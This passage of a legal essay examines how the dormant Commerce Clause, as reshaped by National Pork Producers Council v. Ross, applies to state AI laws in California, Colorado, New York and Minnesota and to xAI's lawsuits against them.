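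Six justices thought judges could weigh the law's burdens against its benefits, and five thought the challengers had alleged enough of a burden to weigh, but the challengers still lost, five to four. Barrett wrote separately that the costs were pervasive and would fall mainly outside California, and that she would have let the claim go ahead if judges could have compared the benefits with those costs.

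The four justices behind Part IV-C relied on *Exxon*. The Maryland law in that case had threatened only to move business from one group of out-of-state firms to another, and they thought Proposition 12 might do the same. Pork producers could comply, segregate the pork meant for California, or withdraw from the state, and if some refused to comply, others could take their place.

Roberts answered that producers had less choice than that. Processors cut up each pig and sell the parts to different buyers, so a farmer in Indiana might have to comply without ever wanting to sell in California. Kavanaugh, in a separate opinion that FindLaw reproduces, thought it practically impossible to separate pigs by where their meat would be sold. He added that California, with 13% of the pork market, was too large for many producers to leave.

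Much of this disagreement was about whether the producers could separate their goods by state, and geolocation helps websites do the equivalent with users. In the essay, Goldsmith and Volokh substitute internet platforms for pigs in the passage about complying, segregating or withdrawing. A platform could follow a state's rule everywhere, follow it only for users in that state, or leave. The substitution works well if a site can cheaply treat Californians differently, because then nobody in Indiana has to change anything and the dissenters' main complaint loses its force. It works less well for products that a company cannot easily vary from state to state, which may include AI models.

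### Does the four-justice opinion control?

Goldsmith and Volokh also argue that Part IV-C almost certainly states the holding on *Pike* that lower courts must follow, so harm to a firm's preferred market structure no longer counts. They rely on *Marks v. United States* (1977), under which the holding of a divided Court is the position of the justices who agreed with the result on the narrowest grounds. They consider Part IV-C narrower than Part IV-B because Part IV-B challenges the basis for balancing, while Part IV-C finds one complaint inadequate and leaves the farmers free to plead better facts. Kavanaugh, who disagreed with Part IV-C, also called it controlling.

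Gorsuch did not, writing in a footnote that the decision "depends equally" on both parts and that neither alone explains the result. Only Thomas and Barrett joined the part containing the footnote, so it does not settle the matter. But the logic supports it, because neither ground is simply a narrower version of the other. Suppose a state law passed for moral reasons does enormous damage to interstate trade. The challenger loses under Part IV-B, because judges cannot weigh the moral benefits against the economic harm, but the case goes on under Part IV-C. If a law's benefits are instead purely financial and it disrupts only a few firms' ways of working, the challenger loses under Part IV-C, but Part IV-B does not bar the claim.

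In *United States v. Davis* (2016), the Ninth Circuit held that one opinion in a divided decision binds lower courts only if it is a logical subset of another that supports the same result, and that otherwise only the result binds them. By that standard, Part IV-C does not control, and Goldsmith and Volokh's "almost certainly" is too strong.

This may make little practical difference in the Ninth Circuit. In its 2021 ruling on Proposition 12, that court held that higher compliance costs alone are not a significant burden on interstate commerce, and the Supreme Court affirmed the judgment. A state defending an internet law there can cite that ruling and *Exxon*, whatever the status of Part IV-C. Its case would be weaker before the Supreme Court. Only four justices in *Ross* were willing to extend *Exxon* to pork, and Barrett might well side with the other four if both the costs and the benefits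 were monetary.

### What survives

Pike balancing survives, but the majority's description of it makes it hard for challengers to win without evidence of protectionism. The majority also acknowledged a few decisions against laws that did not discriminate. Most concern transport, such as the cases on mudguards and train length that Preska had used against New York. The farmers cited these too. Gorsuch replied that "Pigs are not trucks or trains", and Goldsmith and Volokh say the same of social media posts. They would apply the transport cases only to laws about the internet's physical equipment or technical protocols. This seems sensible, since a train has to pass through every state on its route with the same number of cars, whereas a website can show different pages in different states.

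They also doubt that inconsistent regulations remain a separate ground for striking down a law, because the majority claimed to survey the whole subject and did not mention that test. The omission is only slight evidence, and the farmers did not face contradictory rules from two states. But the test was already weak, and a real contradiction could still count under *Pike*, as in the example of SafeBook and North Carolina.

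Laws that control prices in other states remain vulnerable. Minnesota penalized makers of generic drugs for excessive price increases on drugs that reached patients in the state, even if the manufacturer had sold them to a wholesaler elsewhere. In *Association for Accessible Medicines v. Ellison* (2025), the Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Minnesota, upheld an order blocking the law because it controlled the price of sales wholly outside the state. That is not an obvious reading of *Ross*, in which the Supreme Court explained the price cases as cases about protectionism, but the Court had cited with approval a 2018 decision in which another appeals court struck down a similar Maryland law. Minnesota's law also differed from Proposition 12, which applied to sales in California, because it could apply to a sale with neither a buyer nor a seller in Minnesota.

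The limit that is hardest to define is in the first footnote of *Ross*. The farmers had cited *Edgar v. MITE*, the Illinois takeover case, in which four justices objected to a state's direct regulation of sales elsewhere. Gorsuch suggested that the problem might lie in the "horizontal separation of powers", meaning limits on what one state may do to another that come from the structure of the Constitution as a whole. Illinois had regulated transactions outside the state between people with no connection to it. In the main text he gave clearer examples. A state may not exempt another state's residents from their own state's taxes, or prosecute someone for acts elsewhere that neither caused nor were meant to cause harm within its borders.

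*The Territoriality Principle Without a Clause*, a comment published on The Volokh Conspiracy on the day of the decision, asked where the Constitution contains this principle. Everyone assumes that Michigan may ban the import of cigarettes but not their manufacture in North Carolina, yet no clause states this rule, and states often apply their own law to conduct elsewhere. The Court had removed the question from the dormant Commerce Clause without settling where else it belonged. Other provisions impose some limits. The Due Process Clause, for example, requires a real connection between a state and what it regulates, as Post pointed out in his reply. The broader version of Wisconsin's law would probably pass that test, because one person in every protected conversation would be in Wisconsin.

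The answer matters most for laws with a moral purpose. Joondeph (2024), in *The “Horizontal Separation of Powers” After National Pork Producers Council v. Ross*, asks whether a state may try to change private behavior in other states, or pressure those states to change their policies, because it finds what they allow abhorrent. He expects such disputes to multiply as states fight over abortion, guns and climate change more than over trade. Many supporters of Proposition 12 hoped to change how farmers in other states treat pigs, but the law applied only to pork that companies chose to sell in California.

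## Testing the argument on state AI laws

Goldsmith does not appear to have published anything on whether the dormant Commerce Clause limits state AI laws. He came closest in a draft that his co-author serialised on The Volokh Conspiracy as *The Dormant Commerce Clause and Internet User Protections*. It extends their analysis of tort law to state laws that protect users of internet services. Others have since argued about the Clause and AI. The applications of his reasoning to particular AI statutes below are not his own.

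How the argument applies to a state AI law depends in large part on whether the law tells a company how to treat users in the state, makes it publish facts about a model, or restricts how it trains or releases the model.

### Services to people in the state

California's SB 243 covers companies that offer companion chatbots to users in the state. If a reasonable person might mistake the chatbot for a human, the company must tell users it is a machine. Companies must also have a procedure for handling talk of suicide. If they know a user is a minor, they must remind that user at least every three hours to take a break.

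A company can do all of this for Californians alone. The notices and reminders are added on top of the model without retraining it, and a user in Ohio never has to see them. Goldsmith and Volokh's argument about geolocation applies almost unchanged. The user is a party to the transaction, like the beer drinker in *Healy*, so the harm is not external in Goldsmith and Sykes's sense. But unlike Connecticut's price law, California's law doesn't interfere with other states, and it imposes little burden outside California that would need to be justified.

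A real example is Minnesota's ban on AI tools that "nudify" people by altering a picture of an identifiable person to show realistic intimate parts that the original did not show. xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, sued a few days before the law took effect in August 2026. Ticong (2026), in *Minnesota’s AI ‘Nudification’ Law Already Changed Grok*, reports that xAI also disabled the feature for users in Minnesota, and that its moderation of image-editing prompts from the state rose by more than 10%.

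The Minnesota Attorney General's Office argued in its *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI's Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026) that any financial harm to xAI would be minor, because the company's own evidence showed that it could switch the feature off selectively. The brief deals with free speech, but Goldsmith and Volokh want judges in Commerce Clause cases to also ask whether a company can treat one state differently. xAI would now find it hard to claim that it cannot.

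*Executive Preemption and the Dormant Commerce Clause After Pataki and Paxton*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, argues that courts should no longer assume, as Judge Preska did, that an online company must follow one state's rule everywhere. It draws this conclusion from *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), in which the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that made certain pornography sites check their visitors' ages and recognized that the internet had changed greatly since the 1990s. The essay adds that AI companies already adapt their products to different countries' privacy laws.

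This argument is persuasive about services, though *Paxton* supports it less than the essay suggests, because it was a First Amendment case about finding out a visitor's age, which is a different problem from finding out which state the visitor is in. The essay also claims that state AI laws do not require uniform national design choices. This is true of California's chatbot law but much less clear for laws about the model itself.

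Geolocation has another limit, which matters more for AI than it did for websites. It locates the user, who may not be the person the law protects. A man in Wisconsin can upload a photograph of a woman in Minnesota, and disabling the feature for users in Minnesota does not protect her from him. When a company can comply with a law this way, the burden is low partly because the law gives up some of its benefit.

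### Disclosure

California's SB 53 applies to companies that train frontier models, defined as those trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. These companies must publish a report when they release a new frontier model and tell the state's emergency office about serious safety incidents, usually within 15 days. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish their approach to assessing and limiting catastrophic risks. Another California law, AB 2013, requires developers to post a summary of their training data before they offer a generative AI system to Californians.

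These duties resemble the spam-labeling requirements that Goldsmith and Sykes defended. The company has to disclose something, but it can keep selling the same product everywhere. Writing a safety report costs far more than adding "ADV:" to a subject line, but very little compared with training a frontier model. The reports may well turn out to be only modestly useful, as the spam labels did, but a challenger would still struggle to show a clearly excessive burden under Pike balancing.

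The comparison with labels is weaker for laws that require companies to disclose their training data. A label gives away nothing of value, but revealing where a company got its data may help its competitors, and the company cannot reveal this to Californians alone. The harm depends on how much detail the state demands. A general summary gives away little, while a full list of sources could weaken the company's competitive position, apart from any paperwork costs.

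California also has an unusual advantage. xAI's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), filed against Colorado, points out that xAI, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are all headquartered in California, although they are incorporated in Nevada or Delaware. When California asks these companies how they manage risk, it is largely regulating decisions that people make in California, so extraterritoriality is a poor objection. Burk's objection that outsiders have no say in the legislature is also poor, since these companies can lobby in Sacramento as residents and employers. Their customers elsewhere may bear some of the cost, but so do customers of any California factory that must obey California law.

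Other states can't rely on this, and they may want their own reports. New York's RAISE Act, which also covers frontier models, gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. A developer can meet both deadlines by meeting New York's, so the two laws do not conflict. But they might repeat the problem of "ADV" and "ADVERT". If New York requires the same facts as California in a different format, developers must do extra work that gives the public almost no new information.

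It would be better for New York to accept California's form, and Goldsmith and Sykes's suggestion about spam labels supports this. A state could ask for a copy of a report filed elsewhere, plus anything it specially needs. SB 53 allows California's emergency office to accept compliance with an equivalent federal rule on reporting incidents, but not with another state's rule. Two overlapping reports are unlikely to trouble a company with $500 million in revenue, and a court would probably uphold both laws. Twenty reports would be a nuisance, and courts could easily miss that combined burden.

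### Training and release

Kevin Frazier, a law scholar, has made the most direct attempt to distinguish AI from pork. He argues that a farmer can build only some pens to California's standards, but a developer trains a frontier model once for everyone, so a state that dictates how the model is trained also determines what people in the other forty-nine states will use. In *Extraterritorial Limits on States as Laboratories of AI Policy*, published in The Regulatory Review, he complains that the debate over laws such as RAISE and Colorado's AI act has paid little attention to limits on states' power to regulate beyond their borders.

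The contrast with pork is less sharp than Frazier makes it, though he is right that training a model is different from showing a notice. Roberts and Kavanaugh thought that pork producers could not easily serve California separately either. Five justices thought the producers had alleged a substantial burden, but the producers still lost. A developer that had to retrain a model for the whole country might also persuade five justices that its burden was substantial, but it would then have to win when the Court weighed that burden against the law's benefits.

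The dispute over Colorado's SB 24-205 shows how hard it is to tell whether a law requires retraining. The law required developers of "high-risk" AI systems to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. A system was high-risk if it was a substantial factor in decisions about matters such as jobs, loans, housing and medical care. Each violation carried a $20,000 penalty.

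xAI argued that the law would force it to change Grok nationwide. Its complaint asserts that every method of compliance means altering the training data, the model's internal workings or its fine-tuning, the later stage of training in which developers adjust a model's behaviour. A few lines later, though, it cites researchers who propose reducing bias by rewriting the system prompt. That is a set of instructions which, as the complaint explains elsewhere, goes into the model at the start of every query. The complaint also describes filters that check a model's answers before they reach the user. A company can vary both by customer without touching the model.

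Nobody has shown that prompts and filters would have been enough to satisfy Colorado. If they worked badly, retraining might have been the only way to take reasonable care. That is a factual question, and xAI would have had to prove its answer. The market-structure rule makes the company's task harder, because merely preferring one national product would not count.

Colorado's law had a more serious geographic problem because it protected Colorado residents wherever they were. xAI gave the example of a healthcare company with no offices in Colorado that uses Grok to make a medical decision about a Coloradan visiting one of its clinics in another state. xAI could be liable even though nothing had happened in Colorado. xAI compared Colorado's law to a Minnesota law on bullion traders that covered sales to Minnesotans anywhere in the world. The Eighth Circuit rejected the Minnesota law in 2022.

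That seems a good argument against applying the law to the visiting patient, but it is a poor one against applying it to a Denver bank that turns down a Denver borrower. The footnote in *Ross* on the horizontal separation of powers was about people with no connection to the regulating state, but xAI admitted having customers in Colorado. A judge could bar the first application without barring the second.

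The example also shows that a business using AI can sort people by state more easily than the developer can. xAI may know that a query came from an employer in Texas but not that the job applicant lives in Boulder, while the employer has the applicant's address. Goldsmith and Volokh's argument is thus much stronger for duties on the businesses that use AI to make decisions than for duties on the developer. A draft bill that Colorado's governor released in March 2026 moved partly in this direction. According to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026), the bill would make the developer responsible for discrimination when a business used the tool as designed, and the business responsible if it had modified the tool or used it in a way the developer didn't intend.

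xAI added that none of the major developers is based in Colorado. This does not make the law discriminatory. Maryland had no oil producers of its own when the Court upheld its law in *Exxon*, and the Court did not treat the law as protectionist merely because the burden fell on outsiders.

New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature first passed it in June 2025, is the hardest case for the states. It would have barred large developers from releasing a frontier model if doing so created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as a hundred deaths or a billion dollars in damage. The act covered models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York, so a developer based elsewhere could escape it by keeping its model out of the state. But blocking New York users would do little to protect them, because a model that helps someone in New Jersey make a weapon is hardly less dangerous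 to New Yorkers. If the law instead stopped the developer from releasing the model anywhere, New York would be deciding for the whole country. New York later amended the act, dropping the ban on release and moving closer to California's disclosure rules.

Goldsmith and Sykes's economic analysis supports the original version more than the legal test does. Suppose, with invented figures, that holding back a dangerous model costs $100 million and prevents $500 million of expected harm, spread evenly across the country. The country gains $400 million, but New York has about 6% of the population, so its share of the benefit is only $30 million. *Pike* balancing counts *local* benefits, so a court that followed *Edgar v. MITE* could strike down a rule that makes the country better off overall. The court might well hesitate to do so, since judges have no good way to estimate the chance of a catastrophe,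 and Barrett would probably doubt that they can weigh lives against money at all.

### The costs case, and a proposed new doctrine

Investors have pressed the argument about national costs hardest. In *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI*, Perault and Ramaswamy (2025) say that Congress should govern the national AI market while states police harmful uses within their borders, and that many state bills, including proposals in California and New York, go too far. They write for Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies and would benefit if they faced fewer rules. The argument may still be right, but the firm's interest is a reason to ask for figures on those national costs.

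They also argue that Congress's failure to act gives states no authority to fill the gap with sweeping laws. But states do not need Congress's inaction to give them authority, because they already have the power to protect their residents, and the Clause only limits how they use it. a16z's own primer, *The Dormant Commerce Clause, Explained*, acknowledges that the doctrine leaves states significant room.

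Like Post's objections, the concern about cost is strongest for small companies. It is a fair criticism of Colorado's law, whose definition of a developer covered anyone who did business in the state and developed an AI system. It is a weaker criticism of SB 53, whose most demanding duties fall on large companies.

In a paper for the Cato Institute (2026), Frazier looks for a rule that does not depend on weighing costs. He proposes an "obstruction doctrine" that would distinguish laws that merely burden interstate commerce from those that structurally obstruct it. He takes it from *Buck v. Kuykendall* (1925), in which Washington State had refused to let a man run a bus line between Seattle and Portland because the route already had enough service. He describes the principles as old ones that courts have never combined into a single framework.

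A modern court could explain *Buck* more simply, as a case about a state shielding existing carriers from competition. RAISE's original ban on release looks a little like Washington's refusal, since both keep a service off the market, but New York was trying to prevent disasters, not protect a local rival. Frazier also distinguishes his doctrine from the dormant Commerce Clause as courts now apply it. His need for a separate doctrine suggests that the current one, after *Ross*, may not produce the result he wants.

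### In court

In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws, including on the ground that they burden interstate commerce. The order criticized a "patchwork" of fifty regimes and singled out Colorado's law. Cooley's *Showdown* explains that the order did not itself override any state law. The Harvard Law Review essay objects that the order treats differences between states as a constitutional injury in themselves, the view Goldsmith and Sykes rejected in 2001.

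LawAI, a law and AI research institute, predicted that the laws named in the order and the best-known state laws on frontier safety would probably survive challenges under the Clause. It acknowledged that the task force might defeat some other law, such as one that burdened out-of-state developers while exempting local ones. This forecast seems sound for disclosure laws but less secure for duties that would actually change a model for everyone.

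xAI tested the theory first. It sued Colorado's attorney general, Philip Weiser, on April 9, 2026, claiming among other things that SB 24-205 regulated conduct in other states and failed Pike balancing. It quoted a 1999 decision by the Tenth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Colorado, which had struck down New Mexico's internet indecency law and said that the internet needed a cohesive national scheme of regulation. That precedent helps xAI more in Colorado than it would elsewhere. But the decision rests on the same picture of the internet as Preska's, and on a broad view of extraterritoriality that *Ross* has since rejected.

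The Justice Department joined xAI's side on April 24 but made a different argument. It used the Equal Protection Clause to challenge the exemption in Colorado's law for efforts to increase diversity or redress past discrimination. Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* notes that the department's complaint does not mention the law's effects on other states. The department may have seen no need to repeat xAI's claims, but it passed over an early chance to make the argument the president had ordered a task force to make.

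Three days later, the court paused enforcement at both sides' request. xAI was to renew its challenge within 28 days of new regulations or a replacement law, and Colorado then replaced the statute with SB 26-189. The original law remained a political target after its repeal. *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) reports that a federal proposal cited it in July.

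xAI's other cases have turned on different questions. In *xAI v. Bonta*, it is challenging AB 2013, mainly as compelled speech and a taking of its trade secrets. A trial judge refused to block the law, and Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers* reports that California has asked the Ninth Circuit to uphold that refusal. In the Minnesota case, Judge Donovan Frank denied a preliminary injunction on September 4, 2026, partly because xAI had waited almost three months to sue. He did not decide whether the law violates the First Amendment, and xAI has appealed. No court appears to have ruled yet on whether the dormant Commerce Clause invalidates a state AI law.

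### In Congress

Congress could settle much of this by passing a preemption law, but it has repeatedly declined. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. Ropes & Gray's *Examining the Landscape and Limitations of the Federal Push* (2026) reports that Congress later declined to put a similar ban into a defense bill. These decisions do not protect the states from the dormant Commerce Clause, but they make it harder to argue that judges should impose national uniformity when Congress has declined to.

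Later proposals have been narrower. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* describes a bipartisan draft that would make large developers address and disclose catastrophic risks. In return, it would stop states for three years from enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models". That restriction roughly matches the one Andreessen Horowitz favors, and it would meet Frazier's objection without a new constitutional doctrine. It probably wouldn't affect California's chatbot law, but it could block enforcement of SB 53.

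The White House framework of March 2026 instead targets state laws that impose an "undue burden". Just Security traces this phrase to the dormant Commerce Clause and criticizes it for having no settled meaning in preemption law. If Congress adopted the phrase without defining it, judges would have to decide how much burden is too much, as they do now under Pike balancing.
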